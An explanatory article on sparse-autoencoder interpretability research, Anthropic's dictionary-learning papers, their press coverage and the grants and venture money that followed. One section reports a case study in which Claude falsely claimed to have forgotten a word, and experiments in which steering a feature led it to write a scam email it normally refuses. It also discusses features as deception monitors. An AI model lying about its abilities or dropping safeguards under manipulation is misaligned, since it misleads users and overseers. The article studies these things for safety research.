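# Venture and Philanthropic Funding for AI Interpretability after Anthropic's Dictionary-Learning Results

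## How dictionary learning works and who pays for such research

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A neural network learns from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, so its makers can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published two widely reported papers on a partial remedy called dictionary learning: *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). Venture capitalists and philanthropists then funded interpretability groups outside the large laboratories, above all the company Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. It is hard to judge how much the published results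 influenced that funding without knowing what the method does and how each kind of funder decides what to support.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could tell what an activation represented by looking at which neurons were active.

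A neuron in a language model seldom represents just one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If an activation consists of two numbers, that space is like a sheet of paper and a concept is an arrow on it. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n arrows at right angles to one another,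 but the number that fit almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these arrows are not exactly at right angles, one concept's presence makes others seem faintly present too. This interference stays low if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

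### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, then a short list of numbers hides a much longer list of concepts, of which only a few are present at once. Dictionary learning tries to recover the longer list. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items drawn from a large learned set of directions, and the usual tool is a small extra network, the sparse autoencoder or SAE. The SAE has two steps. For an activation x,

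f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x' = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. W_e is a table of learned weights, b_e a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, has one entry for each feature, a feature being one learned direction that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its entry in f, to rebuild the activation as x'. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

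loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total size of f, weighted by a chosen number λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

A toy case shows the parts at work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the squeeze with three colours in two dimensions; here the three concepts are bridges, Korean text and citations. Give them these arrows, each of length one:

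| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) |
| Korean text | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Citations | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Neither number can be interpreted alone, because all three concepts affect the first one. Suppose the encoder uses the same three arrows as its weights, the offsets are zero and λ = 0.1. A text about a bridge produces the activation (2, 0). Multiplying this by each arrow gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which matches the original activation exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

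For a Korean text about a bridge, with both concepts at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), the encoder gives f = (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87). The SAE identifies the right two concepts but at half their true strength, and the loss rises to 1.2. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method could recover anything from it. Dictionary learning therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible concepts are present at once.

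Training finds the arrows from a very large number of activations, without labels for concepts such as bridges or Korean. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their penalty multiplies each entry of f by the length of its arrow. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the entries and lengthening the arrows.

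Real reconstructions are also far from perfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activations with a 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Labels, steering and probes

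A trained SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. With millions of features, the work has to be automated, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Position*. A language model receives some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that do not, and proposes a concept that distinguishes them. A model then marks which new texts contain that concept, and the label is scored on how well those marks match the feature's actual activity.

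A label is best treated as a hypothesis, even when it scores well. Sharkey and colleagues warn that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and that the apparent meaning can change depending on which collection of texts is used.

Researchers test the hypothesis by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs and observing what changes. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the standard method. The researcher runs the SAE and records the reconstruction error, x − x', then sets the chosen feature to a new value, decodes, and adds the error back to preserve whatever the SAE missed. The result goes to the remaining layers. This procedure moves the activation along the feature's arrow by the new value minus the old one. In the toy case, raising "Korean text" from 0 to 3 moves the bridge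 activation from (2, 0) to (0.5, 2.6).

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from May 2024, was Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Nobody had retrained the model or added hidden instructions to the prompt, so steering is good evidence that a feature affects behaviour. It doesn't show that steering is the best way to control a model. On a benchmark that scores steered text for fluency, relevance and use of the wanted concept, SAE steering scored close to LoRA, a form of retraining that needs relatively little compute, once Jørgensen and Hansen had used labelled data to choose the features. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

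The usual low-compute alternative to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for detecting a concept is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A researcher who wants to detect Korean text gathers examples with and without it, then fits one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for Korean and low otherwise. A probe needs labelled examples and finds only what someone thought to look for. But Peng and colleagues point out that it works on the original activation, whereas a classifier built on an SAE works from an imperfect copy. They conclude that the SAE's strength is finding concepts that nobody had specified beforehand. This matters considerably to funders because tools for discovery have different customers from tools for dependable monitoring or control.

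### Shares and grants

Interpretability research requires money for salaries and computing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) covers one layer of one model and, according to Sharkey and colleagues, typically has more parameters than that layer. Outside the large AI companies, the money has come mostly from venture capital and grants.

A venture-backed company sells new shares to investors in successive rounds, usually starting with a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Each round implies a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev use the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million shares, about 2.5 per cent of the company, at $15.46 each. It had 388 million shares in total, counting every class of share and option. At $15.46 each,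 these implied a valuation of $6 billion, the figure that newspapers reported.

Their contract also guaranteed them at least their money back in a sale or liquidation, ahead of all other shareholders, and more than that if the company went public. After adjusting for such terms, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. They also found that the reported valuations of 135 American companies priced above $1 billion were on average 48 per cent too high. A headline valuation is therefore a poor measure of investors' confidence in a technology.

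Venture investors expect most of their companies to disappoint. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss, while the 6 per cent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. Later data show the same pattern, including more than 27,000 investments from 2009 to 2018 cited in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023). Investors also can't easily identify the winners in advance. At one successful firm, the scores that partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of just 0.1 with the eventual returns.

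Small early rounds are one way to deal with that ignorance. Kerr and colleagues imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. An experiment might have a one-in-ten chance of showing that the odds of success are really 10 per cent. After that result, the project would be worth $890 on average, so the experiment is worth buying at any price below $89. On this reasoning, a seed investment may be little evidence that the investor thinks a method works, because the investor may be paying to find out.

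A grant gives the funder no shares and no financial return. Staff at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, usually find potential recipients themselves. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes a first conversation, an investigation that typically takes one to three months, and a written case that senior staff approve or reject. Individual officers have considerable latitude. *Our Grantmaking So Far* reported in 2017 that senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking, which left room for grants that met a looser standard.

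The other route is a request for proposals, a public call for applications on stated subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, had a budget of roughly $40 million and included interpretability among its 21 research areas. Applicants were asked for a 300-word expression of interest, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project in its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

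Some philanthropic funders accept a high risk of failure. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* rates a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as no better than one of the same size with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, and explicitly compares this approach to venture capital. In an earlier essay, Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail.

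### Three explanations for the money

Three rival accounts could explain why funders gave money to interpretability groups after Anthropic's papers. In evidence-based funding, funders gave because test results made them think the method was more likely to work. In prestige-based funding, they gave because of who did or backed the work, and would have given without the results. In long-shot funding, they thought success was unlikely but so valuable that even a small chance justified the cost.

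These can all be true of one decision, because they affect different parts of the same calculation. A funder weighs the probability of success times its value against the cost. In the $110 project, where success is worth $10,000, a laboratory result that raises the probability from 1 to 2 per cent turns an average loss of $10 into an average gain of $90. That result changes the decision, even though the funder still expects to lose the money 98 times in 100. If success were worth $100,000, the project would be worth funding at 1 per cent, and the laboratory result would not affect the decision.

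A research group's reputation can also be evidence for its claims. Outsiders could not fully check Templeton and colleagues' results, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary and they withheld the model's size and the units on some plots. A funder may reasonably give more credit to a group whose earlier findings have held up. Coefficient Giving defends this practice in general terms, saying it looks for people with strong records because, in its experience, past performance predicts future results. But a laboratory's success in research is some evidence that its next finding will be sound, and much weaker evidence that a different company can sell tools built on that finding.

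Funding counts as prestige-based here only if the investor would have paid the same amount had the experiments failed or never taken place. An investor who trusts a result more because Anthropic published it is still acting on the result, so that investment does not qualify.

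## What the feature papers of 2023 and 2024 showed, and how they reached the public

Anthropic's two papers on dictionary learning bear on three claims, and a funder could accept one without accepting the others. The first is that features exist, meaning that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that people recognise as concepts. The second is that features can steer a model in the expected way. The third, which matters most to a funder, is that features are useful for making models safer or for building products. By the summer of 2024, several groups had tested whether features exist and Anthropic had demonstrated steering on chosen examples, but hardly anyone had tested whether features are useful.

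### Work outside the large laboratories

Olshausen and Field used dictionary learning in the 1990s to model neurons in the brain's visual system, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied a version of it to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed it as one of three possible remedies for superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge worked on the problem at Conjecture, a venture-backed company, and that December they published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

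They began with artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a real network. They generated activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a known list, which held twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Then they trained an SAE on the activations alone and checked whether its directions matched the list. It recovered almost all of them when the sparsity penalty was within a certain range, the top of which was nearly ten times the bottom. This slightly surprised them, since an SAE could in principle rebuild the data accurately from the wrong directions.

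The Conjecture team's test on a real language model, a small one with six layers, was inconclusive. They had no list of true features to check against, so they compared SAEs of different sizes, reasoning that two SAEs that had both found the true features would agree. The SAEs often disagreed. The team also roughly estimated how many features the model contained and warned that, if the estimate was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and guessed that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

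Sharkey also supervised a follow-up project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (named for their approximate parameter counts). They scored features with the usual automated method, in which GPT-4 described each feature and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

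The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Even the highest-scoring one responded to more than one concept, the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names. On average, though, SAE features scored well above random directions and above directions from two older statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

The reconstructions also left a lot out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the real activations in one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

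The experiments needed little computing power, with one training run taking less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Some of the support was philanthropic. The Long Term Future Fund supported one researcher, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported another. This support came before Anthropic published either of its dictionary-learning papers, so those results cannot explain it.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

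*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a deliberately simple language model, with a single layer containing 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion of its activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 were active so rarely that the researchers set them aside.

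One of the clearest features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script.

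The team had picked that feature because it was easy to analyse. To find out whether typical features were as clear, team member Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from across each one's range of activity, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not guess what they represented, and 12 for features. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

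Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions the features captured. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened the predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer did, so the features recovered 79 per cent of its contribution. A much larger SAE, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 per cent. The researchers advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected each further gain to require more features than the last.

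The team ran two further checks to test whether the features were an accident of the method. In the first, it trained a second model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The typical feature had a counterpart whose activity correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

In the other check, they shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Most of the features they could interpret responded to just one token, so they concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure. That conclusion looks less secure now that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) has reported broadly similar SAE quality scores for random and trained models. A high automated score is therefore weaker evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

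Bricken and colleagues said they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working. They also acknowledged that results from a one-layer model might not carry over to larger models, though they took some reassurance from researchers outside Anthropic who had found interpretable features in models with several layers.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

The main doubt about the method was whether it would scale. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the Pythia study, was now a co-author.

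Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many of the features in the two larger SAEs were dead, which this time meant inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
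| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

Each SAE explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations of a single layer, so up to 35 per cent was missing from the reconstruction.

The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, in more than one programming language. It did not respond to a similar misspelling in ordinary English.

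The team had previously relied mainly on human ratings, but now it had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, score pieces of text from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted a feature's proposed meaning. For four features the researchers chose for their simplicity, text that strongly activated them consistently fitted well. The team also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average.

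These scores measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present). Templeton and colleagues said they found sensitivity harder to measure rigorously and mostly left it to future work. This gap matters for safety because a highly specific feature used as an alarm for deception would raise few false alarms but might still miss most of the deception.

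The list of features was also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. A concept was much more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion working features. They thought that, without a more efficient method, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had. Conjecture's researchers had raised the same concern about computing power in 2022.

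### Steering and safety in the Sonnet experiments

To test whether features affect behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed them at values well outside their normal range, often five or ten times the highest value observed. When they raised the programming-error feature while Claude was processing correct code, it produced a false error message. When they set the same feature to a strongly negative value, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced. Claude also wrote a fraudulent request for money, which it normally refused to do, when they raised a feature for scam emails.

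These demonstrations of cause and effect are persuasive because the researchers worked out what each feature meant, from the text that activated it, before they changed it. But they reported individual examples rather than success rates across many features and prompts, and they said they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering a model. A company choosing a method of control would need both the success rates and the comparison.

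The closest the researchers came to testing whether features are useful for safety was a case study of deception. They asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude replied that it had, although a model of this type cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. A feature associated with inner conflict was active just before that reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

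The example is suggestive, but the team already knew the answer was false when they looked for a relevant feature. One prompt cannot show whether such a feature would make a useful lie detector, which would have to work on conversations where nobody knew the truth in advance, without raising too many false alarms.

The researchers also compared features with a simple kind of linear probe. For a few concepts, they took the small sets of examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The resulting directions were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, even where the SAE feature had succeeded. This favours SAEs when labelled examples are scarce, but it is weak evidence about the usual case, in which a developer can collect hundreds or thousands of examples. The researchers left open whether the advantage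 would matter in practice. When other groups ran fuller comparisons in 2025, SAEs mostly failed to beat simpler methods.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features seemed plausibly useful, but that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They added that finding a feature for deception or power-seeking should not by itself change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will probably represent betrayal, whether or not it would ever betray anyone.

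### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other large laboratories soon published work on SAEs. In June 2024 OpenAI described a 16-million-feature SAE it had trained on GPT-4. Its researchers replaced the usual sparsity penalty, which tends to make a feature's measured strength too low, with a rule that avoids this problem by keeping only a fixed number of the most active features for each token.

Google DeepMind followed in July with Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Gemma Scope was probably more valuable to outside researchers than another result on a private model, because anyone could download the SAEs and the models and check the features. Few academic groups or startups could have afforded to train that many SAEs.

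By August 2024, researchers at three competing companies, and a small group with philanthropic support, had all trained SAEs on different models and found features that people could interpret. Funders therefore no longer had to rely on Anthropic's reputation to believe this basic finding. But the new work did little to settle whether the features were useful, and GPT-4 predicted poorly from OpenAI's reconstructed activations, which pointed to a serious difficulty.

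Researchers also still disagreed about what it means for a feature to exist. An SAE can produce directions with recognisable meanings even if the model doesn't compute with those exact directions. Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several, as when Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE and eleven more specific ones in their largest. Sharkey suspected that SAE features were often too fine-grained to match the distinctions the network uses. By summer 2024, there was strong evidence that SAEs find interpretable directions, but much weaker evidence that these are the units the model computes with.

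### Golden Gate Claude and the press

Most people who heard about this research encountered it through a demonstration. On 23 May 2024, two days after the Sonnet paper came out, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. When asked for a love story, it would describe a car longing to cross the Golden Gate Bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". He called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird".

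Anthropic said that it wanted people to see the impact its interpretability research could have, and described the intervention behind Golden Gate Claude as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that the researchers altered one feature out of millions. But its effect on the model's answers was broad, and the bridge came up in reply to most questions, including many unrelated to it. Golden Gate Claude therefore gave businesses little evidence about whether steering could make a chatbot slightly more polite without changing anything else.

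The announcement also linked the demonstration to safety. Anthropic said that the same technique could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime and deception, which Templeton and colleagues had already done. It also expressed the hope that, with further research, the work could help make models safer. A reader could easily miss the difference between the demonstrated result and the hope.

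The New York Times covered the paper under a modest headline that described AI's black boxes as "a little less mysterious". Newspapers elsewhere, including Deccan Herald in India, reprinted the article. A caption in the Malaysian reprint, The Star's *AI’s black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), said that the researchers claimed to have found clues to how language models work, "possibly helping to prevent their misuse". The summary in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* was similarly careful, reporting that features could change how the model behaved and that the researchers believed this could help companies control their models.

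Other outlets went further. Time reported that Anthropic had announced a "breakthrough" towards understanding neural networks, and compared the technique to scanning a model's "brain". *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), an episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork, called the Golden Gate experiment "a major breakthrough in understanding how large language models work". Extending the method from a toy model to a commercial one was a substantial advance, but the SAEs covered one layer of Claude, left up to a third of that layer's variance unexplained and missed many concepts that the model had clearly learned. The researchers had identified some of the concepts that Claude represents, but for the most part they had not worked out how it uses them to reach an answer.

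Press coverage went furthest beyond the evidence in its claims about control. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* said the work offered hope that AI companies "will soon have much more control over their creations". It cited comments to The New York Times by Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor, who had compared the research to the basic biology that helped people to cure diseases. The comparison is a reasonable argument for funding interpretability, but it hardly supports the word "soon". Basic biology has often taken decades to produce a treatment, and the Sonnet paper gave no timetable.

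Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, covered the work in the week of publication. It reported that Anthropic had identified more than 10 million features, which is close to the number still in use in the largest SAE. The researchers had found these features through dictionary learning, but the newsletter called them "information data points" and said that the researchers had then applied dictionary learning to find patterns in the model. An investor who relied on this account would have known that Anthropic had announced something important, but would have had little basis for judging whether another company could build a product on it.

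## Philanthropic grants for interpretability, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy was funding interpretability research well before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, and a leading Anthropic researcher had helped it decide what research to ask for. After Anthropic's papers, funders began to require evidence that a method was more useful than simpler alternatives. The public record of grants is incomplete, so it is harder to tell whether they also gave more money.

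### The 2021 request for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intended. Interpretability was one of four subjects. Applicants to the *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and those who did outstanding work might later be able to apply for larger and longer grants.

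Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and later an author of both dictionary-learning papers, wrote the description of the interpretability work that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published in *Interpretability* on behalf of Open Philanthropy. Olah argued that testing can catch only the safety problems people think of in advance. In ordinary software, engineers find many unexpected problems by reading the code. He proposed treating a network's parameters as a compiled program that researchers could translate back into understandable steps.

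This was a distant goal in 2021. The largest piece of a network anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, and nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. Olah therefore preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. He did not ask applicants to show that their methods beat other ways of making a model safer.

One problem Olah wanted applicants to work on was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls, the connection is much harder to interpret. Olah suggested superposition as a possible cause and asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into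 a larger one without polysemantic neurons.

Open Philanthropy decided that the problem was worth funding before anyone had good evidence that dictionary learning could solve it. Anthropic tried to solve roughly the same problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) two years later.

Trust in Olah rested on work that other researchers could check, so his part in the request does not make the resulting grants prestige-based. Anthropic was less than a year old and had little reputation of its own. Olah was known for earlier research on image-recognition networks, some of it published with code that let other people reproduce the results. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and gave Olah credit.

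The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, but not how much each received. Only six appear to have been in the interpretability group, including David Bau of Northeastern University, Ruth Fong of Princeton and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto. Most of the others worked on human feedback or on making models truthful, so counting the whole $14.5 million as interpretability funding would be a serious overestimate.

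### Northeastern University and Leap Laboratories

Open Philanthropy kept funding Bau's laboratory. In November 2022 it gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023, the month before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, it awarded $116,072 for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in the laboratory (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023).

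The next award, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*, was $1,095,017 over two years, almost double the 2022 award of the same length. Anthropic's results may have encouraged the increase, but Bau was by then an established grantee, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2021 that good work could lead to larger grants. The announcement gives no reason beyond the grant's place in Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI.

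Philanthropists also helped start an interpretability company, Leap Laboratories, before Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers. On 14 April 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported individuals and new projects, gave its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, $195,000 to set up a research organisation. She wanted to build a system that would apply interpretability methods automatically to many kinds of model, and to fund long-term research with its commercial revenue.

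The grantmakers' summary in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* (2023) mentions Rumbelow's publications and doctorate, and says that she and Chris Watkins had made findings in mechanistic interpretability that "received much attention from the AI research community". These are reasons to trust the researcher, but the summary contains no evidence that the proposed system would work or that customers would pay for it.

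Rumbelow's grant was large for the Long-Term Future Fund, more than four times its average of about $43,000. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million in total.

Open Philanthropy gave the company another $230,000 for model-agnostic interpretability, meaning methods that do not depend on a particular model's design, unlike an SAE, which learns from one model's activations. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* attributes the decision mainly to an external technical adviser's recommendation. That is unusually candid, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the advice, so it is unclear whether the grant was evidence-based. The adviser may have examined Rumbelow's results closely or relied on her reputation.

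### Small grants for sparse autoencoders

In May 2024, Tom McGrath, a former Google DeepMind researcher, asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and discuss them in public. In *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, he proposed to compare the available ways of training sparse autoencoders and publish what he learned. He would start with GPT-2 Small, an old and freely available language model, and move on to models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters if money allowed. He would spend all the money on computing. He thought that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that he could not reproduce the major laboratories' results.

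McGrath raised $4,025, of which $4,000 came from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda explained his donation in far more detail than Open Philanthropy gave for any of its much larger interpretability grants. He wrote that new ways of training SAEs were appearing quickly, including one in an Anthropic update that April, but that researchers had tested them with "wildly varying amounts of rigour". He added that few people were trying to replicate the methods or find out how well they worked together. He also thought highly of McGrath's earlier papers, although McGrath had not worked on SAEs before.

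Nanda had reservations too. He was reluctant to fund the full amount because Google DeepMind was looking into some of the same questions and hoped to release its own SAEs. He was right to worry about duplication, since Google DeepMind released its SAEs, called Gemma Scope, in July. He said that he knew little about McGrath's engineering skills and hadn't thought hard about the exact sum because it was small. He disclosed that he had encouraged McGrath to apply and had mentored Joseph Bloom, one of McGrath's collaborators.

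This funding was clearly based on evidence. Anthropic's work was one reason the project seemed worthwhile, but Nanda was paying for a check on several published methods, and Anthropic's was only one of them. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath 2024) described an SAE trained on a model about as large as the largest in McGrath's proposal. By the time it appeared in September 2024, McGrath was chief scientist of the new company Goodfire.

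Other small grants supported shared research tools. Bloom and another collaborator, Johnny Lin, already had funding for Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up the features in published SAEs. Austin Chen of Manifund described both men as past Manifund recipients when he approved McGrath's grant. Manifund donors and Lightspeed Grants paid for a set of SAEs covering GPT-2 Small. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, advice from Anthropic and others had made the training faster and more efficient.

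### Interpretability grants by year

The table below includes grants for which the funder or funding platform has published the recipient and the sum, and has described the work as interpretability or work on SAEs. It lists multi-year grants in full under the year of the award. It excludes Transluce, a donor-funded nonprofit laboratory, as well as requests for proposals and the April 2022 awards, which have no individual sums. It also excludes Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 grant for Timaeus, which studies how training data and model design affect what a model learns, because the published summary does not describe the work as interpretability.

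Funding totals for AI safety as a whole don't measure how much went to interpretability. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, for example, cover everything each funder supports in the field, from technical research to policy.

Some of the grant information comes from the records of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) describes a grant for research, teaching materials and mentoring under Atticus Geiger. In the table, "unconfirmed" means the year of the award is uncertain.

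| Award date | Funder | Recipient | Sum | Work or method funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (David Bau) | $562,128 | Interpreting language models |
| April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Jessica Rumbelow | $195,000 | Automated methods for many kinds of model |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (Sam Marks) | $116,072 | Mechanistic interpretability |
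| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Northeastern (David Bau) | $1,095,017 | Interpreting language models |
| May 2024 | Manifund donors | Tom McGrath | $4,025 | Sparse autoencoders |
| September 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Atticus Geiger's group | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring |
| Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy | Eleuther AI (Nora Belrose) | $2,642,273 | Interpretability research and hiring |
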